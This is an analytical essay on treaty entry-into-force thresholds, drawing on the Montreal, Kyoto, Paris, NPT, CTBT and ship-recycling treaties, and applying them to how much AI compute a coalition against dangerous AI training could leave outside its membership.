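The Montreal Protocol limits substances that destroy the ozone layer. Under *Article 16*, as published by the UN Environment Programme, it could enter into force on 1 January 1989 at the earliest, and only once at least eleven states or regional organisations representing two-thirds of estimated 1986 world consumption of these substances had ratified it. Together, these thresholds prevented either a few large consumers or eleven small ones from bringing the treaty into force by themselves.

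The protocol also required that its parent treaty, the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, had met its own entry requirement of 20 ratifications. The clause did not count a ratification by the European Community in addition to those of its member states. According to a note in the treaty text published by Qanoon, an Omani legal site, states met all the conditions in time for the earliest date.

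The protocol's trade limits depended on this clause. Article 4 of the original text gave the parties one year from entry into force to ban imports of the controlled substances from non-parties. They then had to list products containing those substances, such as refrigerators, and restrict those too. The text published by Britain's foreign ministry, FCDO (1990), defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports. From 1993 a party could no longer subtract its exports to non-parties, so every tonne it sold them counted against its own consumption allowance.

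The restrictions could start only after entry into force, so the states imposing them would already account for about two-thirds of the market. An outsider faced a large penalty from the start, and the penalty grew with each new party. Under Article 4, the parties could also exempt a non-party that proved it was obeying the limits, so that the penalty fell on free-riders and not on states that complied without ratifying.

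Every member of the United Nations eventually joined. It is hard to establish how much of that was due to the trade limits, because cheaper substitutes also appeared and, from 1990, a fund paid developing countries to switch.

#### The blocking share

Any share rule gives some group of states the power to stop the treaty. Let t be the share that the clause requires and b the share held by states that refuse to ratify. The others hold 1 − b, and they fall short if 1 − b < t. So the refusing states can block the treaty if

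b > 1 − t.

Under Montreal's two-thirds rule, states with more than one-third of the total could block entry into force. Under the 55 percent rules of Kyoto and Paris, the blocking share is anything above 45 percent. A higher threshold protects better against premature obligations, but each percentage point added to it lowers the share needed to block by one point. At a threshold of 90 percent, a single state with 11 percent has a veto.

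A state can also acquire a veto when other states refuse to join, as happened with the Kyoto Protocol. If a treaty requires states with a combined share t to enter into force, and states with a combined share r have already refused, another state with share s becomes indispensable when s > 1 − t − r.

Article 25 of that protocol counted only industrialised countries' carbon dioxide emissions in 1990, as reported by the day the protocol was adopted. The United States had 36.1 percent of the total, and blocking the protocol alone would have taken more than 45 percent. But when President George W. Bush rejected the protocol in March 2001, every other state with more than 8.9 percent (100 − 55 − 36.1) became indispensable.

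| | Share of counted 1990 emissions | Most that could ratify without it or the United States |
|---|---|---|
| European Union (15 members) | 24.2% | 39.7% |
| Russia | 17.4% | 46.5% |
| Japan | 8.5% | 55.4% |

Japan fell just short of a veto. It would have had one if Australia, with 2.1 percent of the counted emissions, had refused first, but Japan ratified in June 2002, the day before Australia's prime minister announced that his country would stay out. By then enough states had ratified to meet the 55-party requirement. The industrialised countries that ratified eventually accounted for 44.2 percent of the counted emissions, and that share could not rise further without Russia.

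Russia's position illustrates the hold-out problem, in which a state whose consent is indispensable can demand concessions or delay. In November 2001 the other parties agreed to raise the credit that Russia could claim for managing its forests from 17.6 to 33 million tonnes of carbon a year. In May 2004 the EU settled its terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization, and President Putin indicated that this would help the protocol's chances. Russia ratified that November, which brought the total to 61.6 percent, and the protocol entered into force 90 days later. Russia might have ratified without these concessions, since its emissions were already well below its limit and it could sell the surplus, but the other parties could not risk withholding them.

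Article 21 of the Paris Agreement kept the 55 percent threshold but counted the greenhouse gas emissions of all parties to the climate convention, industrialised or not. China then accounted for 20.1 percent of the total, the United States for 17.9 percent and Russia for 7.5 percent. China and the United States together could not have blocked the agreement, and adding Russia would have given them barely enough to do so. States met both conditions in October 2016, less than six months after the agreement opened for signature. The wider count helped, and so did letting each country choose its own emissions target, which made the obligations much easier to accept.

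#### A base year that goes out of date

Russia had 17.4 percent of the counted emissions because the Kyoto Protocol's entry-into-force clause used figures from 1990, the last full year before the Soviet Union broke up. By 2004 Russia was emitting about a third less, but its counted share had not changed. The count also left out Ukraine, a large emitter in 1990, because it had not reported its emissions in time.

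With fixed figures, every government knows from the start whose ratification matters, and none can alter the result by changing or re-estimating its output. Montreal's drafters also had a practical reason to accept estimates, since they could not wait for complete data. In a slow-moving industry, the figures stay roughly right for long enough.

To be more current, the Paris Agreement used the latest emissions figures that governments had reported by the day it was adopted. But some of these figures were years old. China's was from 2005 and India's from 2000, so the calculation understated both countries' shares, as their emissions had risen steeply since then.

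This problem would be far worse for computing power. Stanford HAI found that the world's stock grows 3.3-fold a year. At that rate, the chips that exist when negotiators adopt a text will make up only about 9 percent of the stock two years later. If the treaty took as long as Kyoto to enter into force, its shares would be based on a tiny fraction of the chips that existed by then.

### Named states

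If a treaty cannot work without particular states, it can name them as required ratifiers. The IAEA, which promotes civilian nuclear power and checks that states do not divert it to weapons, used a mild version of this approach. Article XXI of its Statute required 18 ratifications, including at least three from Canada, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. This ensured that the agency would start with several of the leading nuclear states as members. Three of the five would have had to refuse to block the Statute, so neither superpower could block it alone.

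The NPT, which commits most of its members never to acquire nuclear weapons, gave only its sponsors a veto over its entry into force. Article IX required ratification by the three depositary governments (the United Kingdom, the Soviet Union and the United States) and 40 other states. Neither superpower would have to accept the treaty without the other, and all three governments already wanted it. China and France also had nuclear weapons but did not join until 1992. If Article IX had required their ratification too, and they had still waited until 1992, the treaty would have entered into force 22 years later than it did.

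The NPT did not become effective as soon as it entered into force. West Germany and Japan, two of the states most able to build a bomb, ratified only in 1975 and 1976, and India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. The drafters had chosen to start with an incomplete membership and enlarge it.

#### How the test ban came to name 44 states

The CTBT, which bans all nuclear explosions, has the strictest entry-into-force clause of all. According to Acronym's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997), a history published by a British disarmament institute, most negotiators gave the clause little thought during 1994 and 1995 because they assumed it would be easy to settle once they had agreed on everything else.

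In the negotiations over the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, India and Australia were among those who favoured requiring a simple number of ratifications, as in the Chemical Weapons Convention. The United States preferred to require 40 states plus the five declared nuclear powers. Russia, Britain, China, Pakistan and Egypt insisted that every state capable of testing nuclear weapons should join before the treaty took effect, which in practice meant the five declared powers plus India, Israel and Pakistan.

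Naming only the eight was awkward, so several governments proposed longer lists in which they would be less conspicuous, such as the 68 countries that the IAEA recorded as having, or having had, nuclear reactors. Iran suggested requiring 65 of the 68, but other delegates immediately saw that the three missing states could be nuclear ones. Allowing a few absences from a list reduces the hold-out problem, but if most of the names are padding, the absentees may be the only states that matter. Britain suggested wording that covered just the eight, but India, China and Israel objected that it singled them out.

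In May 1996 the chairman, the Dutch ambassador Jaap Ramaker, proposed a list of 37 states that were to host important monitoring facilities. India called this coercion and withdrew its facilities from the monitoring network. In June he offered a compromise. If the listed states had not all ratified within five years, but at least 75 states had, the treaty would enter into force 180 days later. Any ratifying state could instead ask for a conference, which could bring the treaty into force by a two-thirds vote. A state that disagreed could postpone its own membership. Russia and Britain rejected the proposal. Acronym judges that it was workable but came too late, was too complicated and relied on a list that had already lost support.

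The final text named the 44 states that took part in the Conference on Disarmament, the negotiating body, as of 18 June 1996 and also appeared on the IAEA's lists of states with research or power reactors. India could not remove itself from those lists as it had from the monitoring network, so it blocked the treaty in the conference, which works by consensus. Supporters then had to take the text to the UN General Assembly for adoption.

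*Annual Report 2025* (2026), from the CTBTO, the organisation preparing for the treaty's entry into force, gives ratification dates that can be used to test the rejected compromise. By September 2001, five years after the treaty opened for signature, about 80 states had ratified, counting Russia. That would have met the requirement of 75 and could have brought the treaty into force in March 2002. A rule like the IAEA's, requiring ratification by any three of the five declared nuclear powers, would have been met in 2000, when Russia joined Britain and France. Either rule would have left the United States, China, India, Israel and Pakistan outside, which supporters of the strict clause wanted to avoid. Some states might also have been slower to ratify if doing so had bound them sooner.

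#### Who is still missing

Persico (2026), in *Tonga ratifies nuclear test ban treaty amid China missile debacle*, reported in July 2026 that the treaty had 188 signatories and 179 ratifications. Nine of the 44 named states were still missing:

- The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but never ratified.
- Russia ratified in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in 2023.
- India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed.

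The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) listed the same nine states that September. Of the five governments that insisted in 1996 that every nuclear-capable state join, only Britain is now a ratifier.

A treaty can lose ratifications before it enters into force, as the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty did when Russia withdrew its ratification. The United Nations' depositary notice, *Russian Federation* (2023), dates the withdrawal to 3 November 2023 and records that Russia remains a signatory and continues to take part in the preparatory organisation. *Что такое ДВЗЯИ*, an explainer in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, says Russia wanted to match the status of the United States, which had said during Trump's first term that it would not seek ratification.

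Egypt links its ratification to other demands. Reaching Critical Will's *The comprehensive nuclear test ban treaty languishes amidst geopolitical standoffs* reports that Egypt argued at one of the treaty's conferences that calls for entry into force were unviable unless states also dealt with universal membership of the NPT and the nuclear powers' duty to disarm. Israel is the only state in Egypt's region outside the NPT, so Egypt's condition depends largely on Israel, another state the treaty names. Hold-outs of this kind differ from Russia's over Kyoto because no single party can meet all the demands.

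Each additional state whose ratification is required makes entry into force less certain, even if that state is likely to ratify. If each of the 44 states had a 95 percent chance of ratifying, independently of the others, the chance that all would ratify is 0.95⁴⁴, or about 10 percent. It would be 66 percent if only the eight nuclear-capable states were required, and over 99 percent if any three out of five states were enough. Governments do not decide independently, and the eight were always the least likely to ratify. But the other 36 names on the list have added obstacles, because they include Egypt, Iran and North Korea, which were not among the eight whose membership the clause was designed to secure. North Korea's inclusion looks sensible in hindsight because it has since tested nuclear weapons, but Egypt has none and can still keep the treaty out of force.

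#### What works without entry into force

The treaty provides for a global network that detects explosions by their shock waves and by the radioactive material they release. The CTBTO reports that 293 of the planned 321 stations and 14 of the 16 laboratories were already installed and certified at the end of 2025. States that have not ratified the treaty also take part. In 2025, for example, the CTBTO certified a station in China and recertified one in the United States.

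The signatories fund the network, and their contributions are becoming less reliable. By the end of 2025 the organisation had collected about 84 percent of that year's dues, compared with about 95 percent a year earlier. The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026) reports that funding problems threaten the monitoring.

Most nuclear-armed states also observe moratoria on testing. The Korea Times quotes the organisation's head, Robert Floyd, as saying that there have been more than 2,000 tests since 1945 but fewer than 12 in the past three decades. India, Pakistan and North Korea, the three named states that never signed, carried out those recent tests. Testing has become rare even though the treaty is not in force, but the treaty can't be the only reason, because the Soviet Union and the United States had stopped testing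 several years before it was written.

A moratorium is also easier to end than a treaty obligation. The draft declaration for the 2025 conference on the treaty stresses that moratoria lack the permanent and binding effect of entry into force (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025). In late 2025 the United States and Russia both threatened to resume testing. In November 2026 Russia's envoy Mikhail Ulyanov said that Moscow was keeping its moratorium but would respond to an American test, according to Vedomosti's *Постпред России пригрозил ответом в случае возобновления ядерных испытаний в США* (2026).

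The CTBT's monitoring network can detect a suspicious event, but a state cannot demand an on-site inspection until the treaty is in force and its executive council exists to approve one, by at least 30 of 51 votes. The lack of inspections matters most for very small explosions, which remote sensors are least able to identify. President Trump has accused Russia and China of testing, which both deny, and there is no agreed way to send inspectors to settle the matter. An AI agreement that relied on site access for verification would lose much more by remaining out of force than the CTBT has, because data centres do not produce shock waves that sensors can detect from a distance.

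### Both sides of an industry

Workers in a few countries cut apart most old ships, often on beaches and in dangerous conditions. The Hong Kong convention regulates both the ships and the yards that scrap them. Ships registered in a member state must go to authorised yards, which may accept only ships that meet the convention's requirements.

Article 17 of the Hong Kong Convention on ship recycling required at least 15 states to join before the treaty took effect. Together they needed 40 percent of the world's shipping tonnage and a recycling volume equal to 3 percent of their own fleets, based on the largest annual amounts from the previous ten years. The treaty needed both kinds of state because those with large fleets would have had too few approved yards on their own, and shipowners could have gone elsewhere if only the states with yards had joined. AI has a similar split between the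 states that make chips and those that use them.

Under a two-sided test, a separate group of countries on each side could hold up the treaty. Bangladesh has a very small share of the world's fleet, so its ratification would hardly have counted under a rule based on tonnage alone. But it has one of the largest ship recycling industries, and the convention needed a few such countries to join.

Because the 3 percent requirement was a share of the members' own fleets, a ratification that added ships could undo progress on recycling capacity. Suppose the members' ships total 400 million tons and their yards can recycle 12 million tons a year, which is exactly 3 percent. If a state with 100 million tons of ships and no yards then ratifies, the ratio falls to 12/500, or 2.4 percent, and the convention is further from entering into force. The requirement still makes sense as a test of whether the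 members' yards can handle their ships.

States took 14 years to meet the conditions. Bangladesh and Liberia, which has one of the world's largest registered fleets, deposited the last two instruments needed on the same day in June 2023. The 22 members then had 45.8 percent of world tonnage and a recycling volume equal to 3.3 percent of their fleets. The clause added 24 months for states and companies to prepare, so the convention entered into force in June 2025, 16 years after its adoption.

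Unlike Kyoto's, these conditions stayed up to date during the wait because they used current tonnage and a moving ten-year window. But a moving window also means governments can't be sure years ahead which ratifications will be enough, because a country's best recycling year eventually drops out of the calculation and some of the progress already made is lost.

### When states do not meet the conditions

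Drafters who fear that a state will hold out can include an alternative route to entry into force, as Ramaker tried to do. Adding one later is much harder. The CTBT's Article VII permits amendments only after entry into force, so the amendment procedure cannot remove a state from the list of those that must ratify first. If the listed states failed to ratify within three years, Article XIV allowed the states that had ratified to hold a conference on speeding up ratification, but not to waive the requirement. Some delegates predicted a "handwringing conference". States held the fourteenth such conference in 2025, and the treaty is still not in force.

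States can also apply a treaty provisionally, before it enters into force. Austria proposed this for the test ban in 1995, with the decision left to a simple majority of the states that had ratified. The best-known precedent is the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which never definitively entered into force. Governments applied it provisionally from 1948 until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995, and its rules governed most of world trade during that time. Provisional application means a hold-out can't block the treaty from taking effect, but a government can usually end it at short notice, and it brings back the risk of accepting limits before a rival does.

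A group of states can put a treaty's rules into its own law instead of waiting for the treaty to enter into force. The European Union did this with ship recycling in 2013, ten years before the Hong Kong convention met its conditions for entry into force. It could do this because requiring cleaner recycling cost its shipowners money but did not threaten anyone's security.

Finally, the willing states could sign a new treaty without the hold-outs, which is why Barrett doubts all-or-nothing rules. The CTBT's ratifiers have not done this in thirty years. Nearly all of them had already promised under the NPT not to acquire nuclear weapons, so a test ban among themselves would add little. The threat not to proceed without the nuclear powers was therefore credible in this case, but it still failed to bring those powers in, because most of them were content with a situation in which no state had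 to ratify and hardly any tested.

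## How much capacity outside a coalition is too much

The Montreal Protocol could begin with two-thirds of the market and the Paris Agreement with 55 percent of the world's emissions, because every tonne a member cut helped, whatever other countries did. An agreement against one dangerous AI system is different because a single developer outside it could build the system. How much capacity a coalition can safely leave outside therefore depends on how its members' efforts combine and how many chips a forbidden training run takes.

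### Sums, weakest links and best shots

A public good is one that everybody enjoys whether or not they helped to provide it. Economists had traditionally assumed that the amount of such a good is the sum of what each person contributes. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that contributions can combine in other ways. If xᵢ is what person i contributes and X is the amount that everyone gets, then:

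- sum: X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ
- weakest link: X = the smallest xᵢ
- best shot: X = the largest xᵢ

His example of a weakest link is a low-lying island where each citizen builds a dike on their own land. The sea comes in at the lowest point, so anyone who builds higher than that gains no extra protection. A vaccine is closer to a best shot, because the first laboratory to succeed can supply everyone and the second adds little.

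Emissions cuts add up across countries. If the countries responsible for 80 percent of emissions halve theirs and the rest do nothing, world emissions fall by 40 percent, which is four-fifths of the cut that full membership would bring. The actual cut would be somewhat smaller because some factories would move to countries without limits, but the members would still get most of the benefit. A dike, by contrast, keeps out very little water if it surrounds only 80 percent of an island.

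The temptation to free-ride also depends on the kind of good. With a weakest-link good such as a dike, a citizen who skimps on their section floods their own house too. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, had people play all three versions in a laboratory and found the least free-riding with weakest links and the most with best shots. That is encouraging for an AI agreement only if each state believes its own refusal would endanger itself too. A state does not believe this if it thinks its own system will be safe or expects to profit by building it first.

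### What kind of good each aim is

Preventing a dangerous AI system from being built anywhere is a weakest-link good, meaning that the effort fails if even one outsider builds one. Outsiders with too few chips for the prohibited training run don't matter unless they pool their chips.

Slowing the leading developers is harder to classify. Limits on them help only until somebody outside the agreement catches up. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best closed ones by four months. If an agreement froze the closed models and the open ones kept improving at the same pace, it would delay the frontier by about four months. The delay might be longer, because some developers train their models on the outputs of better ones (distillation) and would run out of better ones to copy. Each further developer that joins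 adds a delay equal to the gap between it and the next one outside, so who the members are matters more here than their share of the world's chips.

A coalition that wants to keep outsiders behind depends on its least reliable supplier, because one member that sells freely can undo the effect of the others' restraint. But the damage grows with the number of chips that get out, since a few thousand smuggled chips shorten the coalition's lead a little and a few hundred thousand shorten it a lot.

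The benefits of common standards come closest to simply adding up, as they do with emissions cuts. A company that tests its models properly prevents accidents roughly in proportion to how many people use them, so 80 percent coverage provides about 80 percent of the benefit of full coverage.

Some defences are best-shot goods, meaning that the most successful single effort determines how well everyone is protected. For example, if one country develops software that finds and repairs security flaws before attackers can exploit them, and gives it away, everyone is safer. This requires one capable developer and enough time, but the agreement needs to cover hardly any of the world's AI capacity.

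### The time an outsider needs

For a weakest-link aim, the drafters need to know how quickly the outsiders could complete a forbidden training run. Let G be the world's stock of AI chips in H100e and s the share of it outside the agreement, so that outsiders hold G·s. They put a fraction q of this into one run. If each H100e performs r useful operations per second, the run proceeds at G·s·q·r operations per second. A run of F operations in total therefore takes

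T = F / (G·s·q·r).

In September 2025, the largest published estimate of the compute used in a training run was about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for xAI's Grok 4. Suppose F is that figure, G is 20 million, r is 4 × 10¹⁴, and q is 1, which means that the outsiders put every chip they have into the run. The whole world's stock would then perform 8 × 10²¹ operations per second and finish in about 17 hours. Outsiders with 10 percent of the stock would need about 7 days, those with 1 percent about 72 days, and those with 0.1 percent about two years.

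The same formula gives the coverage needed for any chosen delay. For the run to take a year, the outside share must be 17.4 hours divided by the 8,766 hours in a year, or 0.2 percent, so the agreement must cover about 99.8 percent of the world's chips. With 80 percent coverage, which would give a climate treaty most of its possible effect, the run would take outsiders less than four days.

### Better figures for the inputs

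The figure of 20 million for G is already out of date. It comes from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), which appeared in May but counts chips sold by the end of 2025. Some of those were not yet installed, and Epoch thinks between 12 and 16 million H100e were running. About 12 million H100e had been sold by mid-2025. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian report on Epoch's data, says the stock grew 2.6 times over the following year, which implies about 31 million H100e by mid-2026.

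Nobody has published a usable higher estimate for F. In mid-2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, but it found that the training compute of frontier language models had grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that trend continued for a year after Grok 4, somebody has completed a run of about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP without disclosing its size.

The value of r depends on the number format. A rate of 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second is 20 percent of an H100's peak in the 8-bit arithmetic that defines an H100e, and 40 percent of its peak in 16-bit arithmetic, which is more precise but half as fast. The 16-bit reading makes more sense, and a commenter on the forum post *Estimates of GPU or equivalent resources of large AI players* also assumes 40 percent of the 16-bit peak. But major developers now widely use 8-bit formats for training, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip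 Sales*. An outsider that reached 40 percent of the 8-bit peak would double r and halve the time.

The last input, q, is the least certain because it depends on what outsiders decide to do. At present nobody puts close to all the available chips into one project. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, the largest user among the developers it studied, had about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025. That was 10 to 15 percent of the world's working chips, and OpenAI used them for all its work. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has about 2.8 million H100e but needs a dedicated training cluster of only about 128,000, less than 5 percent of that total.

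| Assumptions | 10% outside | 1% outside | 0.1% outside | Coverage at which the run takes a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 7 days | 72 days | 2.0 years | 99.8% |
| G = 31 million | 5 days | 47 days | 1.3 years | 99.87% |
| G = 31 million, 8-bit training | 2 days | 23 days | 233 days | 99.94% |
| G = 31 million, F = 2.5 × 10²⁷ | 23 days | 233 days | 6.4 years | 99.4% |
| G = 31 million, q = 0.05 | 93 days | 2.6 years | 26 years | 97.4% |

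The lower q makes the most difference, but drafters would be unwise to rely on it. A company divides its chips among many uses because it has customers. A government that had decided to race could commandeer those chips, and it might decide to race because its rivals had signed a treaty to stop. A low q is more plausible if the outside chips belong to many states that distrust each other. Ten outsiders with equal stocks and no cooperation have a q of 0.1, but q would rise if one of them rented chips from the others.

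Even at a q of 0.05, the coverage required is far above any threshold in the climate treaties. According to Epoch AI, roughly 10 percent of AI compute has gone to China since 2022, which would be several times the amount that could be left outside the coalition.

### Forty thousand chips

Multiplying the outside share by G gives the outside capacity, and the formula becomes

G·s = F / (q·r·T).

The right-hand side doesn't contain G, so the limit on outsiders' chips is the same however many chips there are in the world. For a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to take outsiders at least a year, they must have no more than about 40,000 H100e. That was 0.2 percent of the world's stock at the end of 2025 and 0.13 percent by mid-2026.

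A single data centre can hold more than this. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a site in Inner Mongolia with about 81,000 H100e of Huawei's own chips. If those chips reach the same fraction of their rated speed in practice, the site could complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in about six months. The world's largest data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has 1.475 million H100e according to Epoch AI, and could do it in ten days. Epoch AI also found that the capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, so a treaty could fail because it left out one data centre.

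Smuggled chips are a problem even if every important state joins. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. The lowest figure is seven times the permitted 40,000. These chips are probably scattered among many buyers, so no single project could easily use them all. But if China joined an agreement and declared only the chips it had bought legally or made itself, the agreement would not cover the smuggled ones.

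Nobody can currently measure coverage precisely enough to tell whether it is 99.8 percent. Most of Epoch's 90 percent confidence intervals for chip sales extend a factor of about 1.5 above and below the central estimate. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* reports that in November 2026 the 96 large sites Epoch tracks held 15.8 million H100e. That is about half of what companies had sold by the middle of the year. Some of the rest was awaiting installation, and much of it was in smaller data centres. Treaty inspectors would see more than Epoch can from satellite images and company accounts, but they would still have to account for nearly every chip sold.

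A limit written as a number of chips would be more practical. Inspectors wouldn't need an accurate world total to check whether any non-member, or any group of them, was approaching 40,000 H100e.

### How growth tightens the threshold

The share of AI compute that can be permitted outside the coalition shrinks as the world's stock grows, and estimates of that growth are fairly similar. Epoch AI finds that the capacity added each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. The total stock roughly tripled in 2025, which is close to both the latest yearly growth factor of 2.6 and the long-run average of 3.3.

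Better methods also reduce the permitted number of chips. When algorithmic efficiency doubles, a developer can train an equally good model with half as many operations, so the F in the formula halves. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, a 2024 paper covering models from 2012 to 2023, estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, efficiency improves about 2.8 times a year, with a range of 1.8 to 5.3.

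Two more recent figures together imply a similar rate. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) reports an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that 16 times as much training compute is worth a lead of about 13 months. Frontier training compute grows fivefold a year, or 5.7-fold in 13 months. Better methods and data would have to supply the remaining factor of 2.8, or about 2.6-fold a year. This rate is a rough inference from a second-hand report, but it falls well within the older range.

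Suppose the stock and algorithmic efficiency both grow by a factor of 2.6 each year, and the danger begins with a model as good as one that takes 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train with mid-2026 methods.

| | Outside capacity at which the run takes a year | World stock | Permitted outside share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | 40,000 H100e | 31 million H100e | 0.13% |
| Mid-2027 | 15,000 H100e | 81 million H100e | 0.02% |
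| Mid-2028 | 6,000 H100e | 210 million H100e | 0.003% |

The last row is very uncertain because the estimates vary widely. The permitted outside capacity in mid-2028 could be from 1,400 to 12,000 H100e, and the share from 0.0004 to 0.006 percent. Even at the top of that range, the permitted share falls over time, so a treaty's coverage requirement would soon be too weak if it were never revised.

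Longer projections are more speculative but support the same conclusion. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projects from past growth that the leading machine in 2030 will perform 2 × 10²² 16-bit operations per second. That is about 20 million H100e, as much as the world had bought by the end of 2025. At 40 percent of its peak speed, this machine could repeat Grok 4's training in about 17 hours.

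A successful agreement would slow some of this growth. If it stopped construction of new data centres, G would level off. Closing the largest research programmes would probably slow improvements in algorithmic efficiency. Members could also stop selling chips to outsiders, whose stock would then grow only as fast as they could make or smuggle chips.

All this assumes that the dangerous level of capability stays fixed. If a coalition worries only about outsiders who match the latest frontier model, F rises about fivefold a year while the stock grows 2.6-fold, so the permitted share roughly doubles each year. That might suit a coalition that keeps developing AI itself, but it wouldn't help one that had agreed to stop.

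### Why the real threshold may be looser

The 40,000 figure may be too low, because a system that could cause a catastrophe may take much more compute than 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers have already completed at least one training run of that size, and the public used the resulting model without a catastrophe. If a dangerous system takes ten times as much compute, outsiders could have up to 400,000 H100e and still need at least a year for the run, so coverage of 98.7 percent would be enough. If it takes a hundred times as much, they could have 4 million, and the coverage needed would drop to 87 percent.

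Nobody knows which of these is right, and F is more uncertain than any other input. Drafters may also be cautious and set the limit well below the level they expect to be dangerous, as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* does, which makes the coverage requirement even stricter. The formula also leaves out skilled engineers and good data, which outsiders need as well as chips. A shortage of either could delay them more than a shortage of chips would.

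A developer also needs compute for more than the final training run. Epoch found that OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly in 2025 between R&D and inference (running finished models for users). In 2024, most of its research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. If both patterns held, final runs took less than a quarter of the total. An outsider that had to copy the whole operation would need at least four times as many chips, so the limit would rise to 160,000 H100e and the coverage needed would fall to 99.5 percent.

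An outsider may not have to copy the whole operation, though. It can skip experiments whose results others have published, and it doesn't need to serve OpenAI's billion or so users. Inference matters more if the danger comes from running many copies of a model at once, for example to conduct research or attack computer networks. In that case, outsiders might be weaker than their share of H100e suggests. By mid-2026 Nvidia's Blackwell chips provided half of the world's computing power but about 73 percent of its estimated capacity to run AI agents. The other half provided the remaining 27 percent, so an outsider with an average mix of those chips would have about half the agent capacity that its H100e share implies. These are estimates of potential, and in a test with one model the newest Blackwell systems achieved only about half the predicted throughput.

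This obstacle is also getting smaller. Epoch found that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance falls by a factor of 9 to 900 each year, depending on the level. A stock of chips that can run only a few copies of a dangerous model one year may be able to run many more the next.

### When a lead is enough

A coalition may only need to delay outsiders long enough to prepare defences, for example by repairing the software that a new model could attack. If three months are enough, outsiders can have four times as many chips as in the one-year case, which again means a limit of 160,000 H100e and coverage of 99.5 percent.

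That calculation starts the clock when the outsiders begin their run. If the coalition keeps developing AI and wants to stay ahead, it should look at the gap between the two sides, which allows much lower coverage. The Institute for Progress estimate equates 16 times as much training compute with a 13-month lead, but only if outsiders cannot distil the coalition's models. Distillation recovers roughly half of the gap. If the lead grows by the same number of months each time the compute ratio doubles, and both sides put the same fraction of their chips into training, the coverage needed is:

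| Lead wanted | Without distillation | With distillation |
|---|---|---|
| 6.5 months | 80% | 94% |
| 13 months | 94% | 99.6% |

For example, the coalition needs four times the outsiders' compute, or 80 percent of the total, to get the shorter lead without distillation. So a coalition that wants only half a year's warning might manage with coverage that would be enough for a climate treaty. These percentages extend a single estimate well beyond the case it was made for, and the gap between the columns is more informative than the exact numbers. Preventing distillation can help the coalition as much as bringing in most of the states that remain outside.

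Open-weight models limit a coalition's lead, whatever its share of chips, because outsiders can download them instead of training their own. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that in October 2026 the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was 6 to 7 months behind the closed frontier in cyber capabilities. As long as the gap stays that short, a coalition that needs a year to prepare its cyber defences would have to stop the release of open-weight models, including those its own members publish.

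## Share of the world's AI compute held by US-aligned states

The United States has a little over 70 percent of the world's AI compute, and China has between 5 and 15 percent. Other countries hold the rest, but there is no reliable published breakdown by country. The range for China is wide mainly because there are several ways to decide which country a chip belongs to.

### Location, owner or user

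Oracle has a data centre at Batam in Indonesia. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* counts it among the overseas sites whose tenants are probably Chinese. If so, the chips there are owned by an American company and used by Chinese ones. A treaty that regulated data centres on its members' territory would cover these chips only if Indonesia joined. One that regulated companies based in member states would cover them once the United States joined, and one that regulated AI developers would cover them only if China joined.

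Epoch AI has estimated national shares by location in two ways, and has separately estimated which companies own the chips. The last column of the table is the remainder after subtracting the other two.

| Epoch AI's estimate | What it measures | Period | United States | China | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip imports | Compute delivered to each country | 2022 to mid-2026 | 72% | About 10% | About 18% |
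| GPU clusters | Performance of known clusters in each country | May 2025 | About 75% | 15% | About 10% |
| Chip owners | Compute that companies own | End of 2025 | 71% (five companies) | Just over 5% | About 24%, including other American companies |

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* bases the import figures on customs records and data on the chips China makes for itself. The figures include only chips delivered since 2022, but the industry has grown so fast that these make up nearly the whole stock. Banyan Hill's investment newsletter *Chart of the Week* gives Epoch's results by year. The United States received 60 to 63 percent of new computing power in each year from 2022 to 2024, about 72 percent in 2025 and 78 percent in the first half of 2026. If it keeps receiving 78 percent while the world's stock grows 2.6-fold a year, it will have about 76 percent of the total by mid-2027.

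According to the newsletter, China received 18 percent of the chips by number but less than 10 percent of the computing power, because its chips are weaker on average. A treaty that counted chips instead of computing power would nearly double China's measured share.

Customs records can be badly wrong. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with smuggling. If neither country records a shipment, the chips are still counted in Malaysia's total after they have left.

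The Epoch AI cluster data are older and include only installations that researchers could identify. The Federal Reserve (2026), which uses the same source up to July 2025, treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds because China discloses so little. This method still gives China a higher share than the others do. The data could understate China's computing power and yet overstate its share, if they miss proportionally more American machines. The age of the data may also explain some of the difference, since Chinese companies' share of the chips has been falling.

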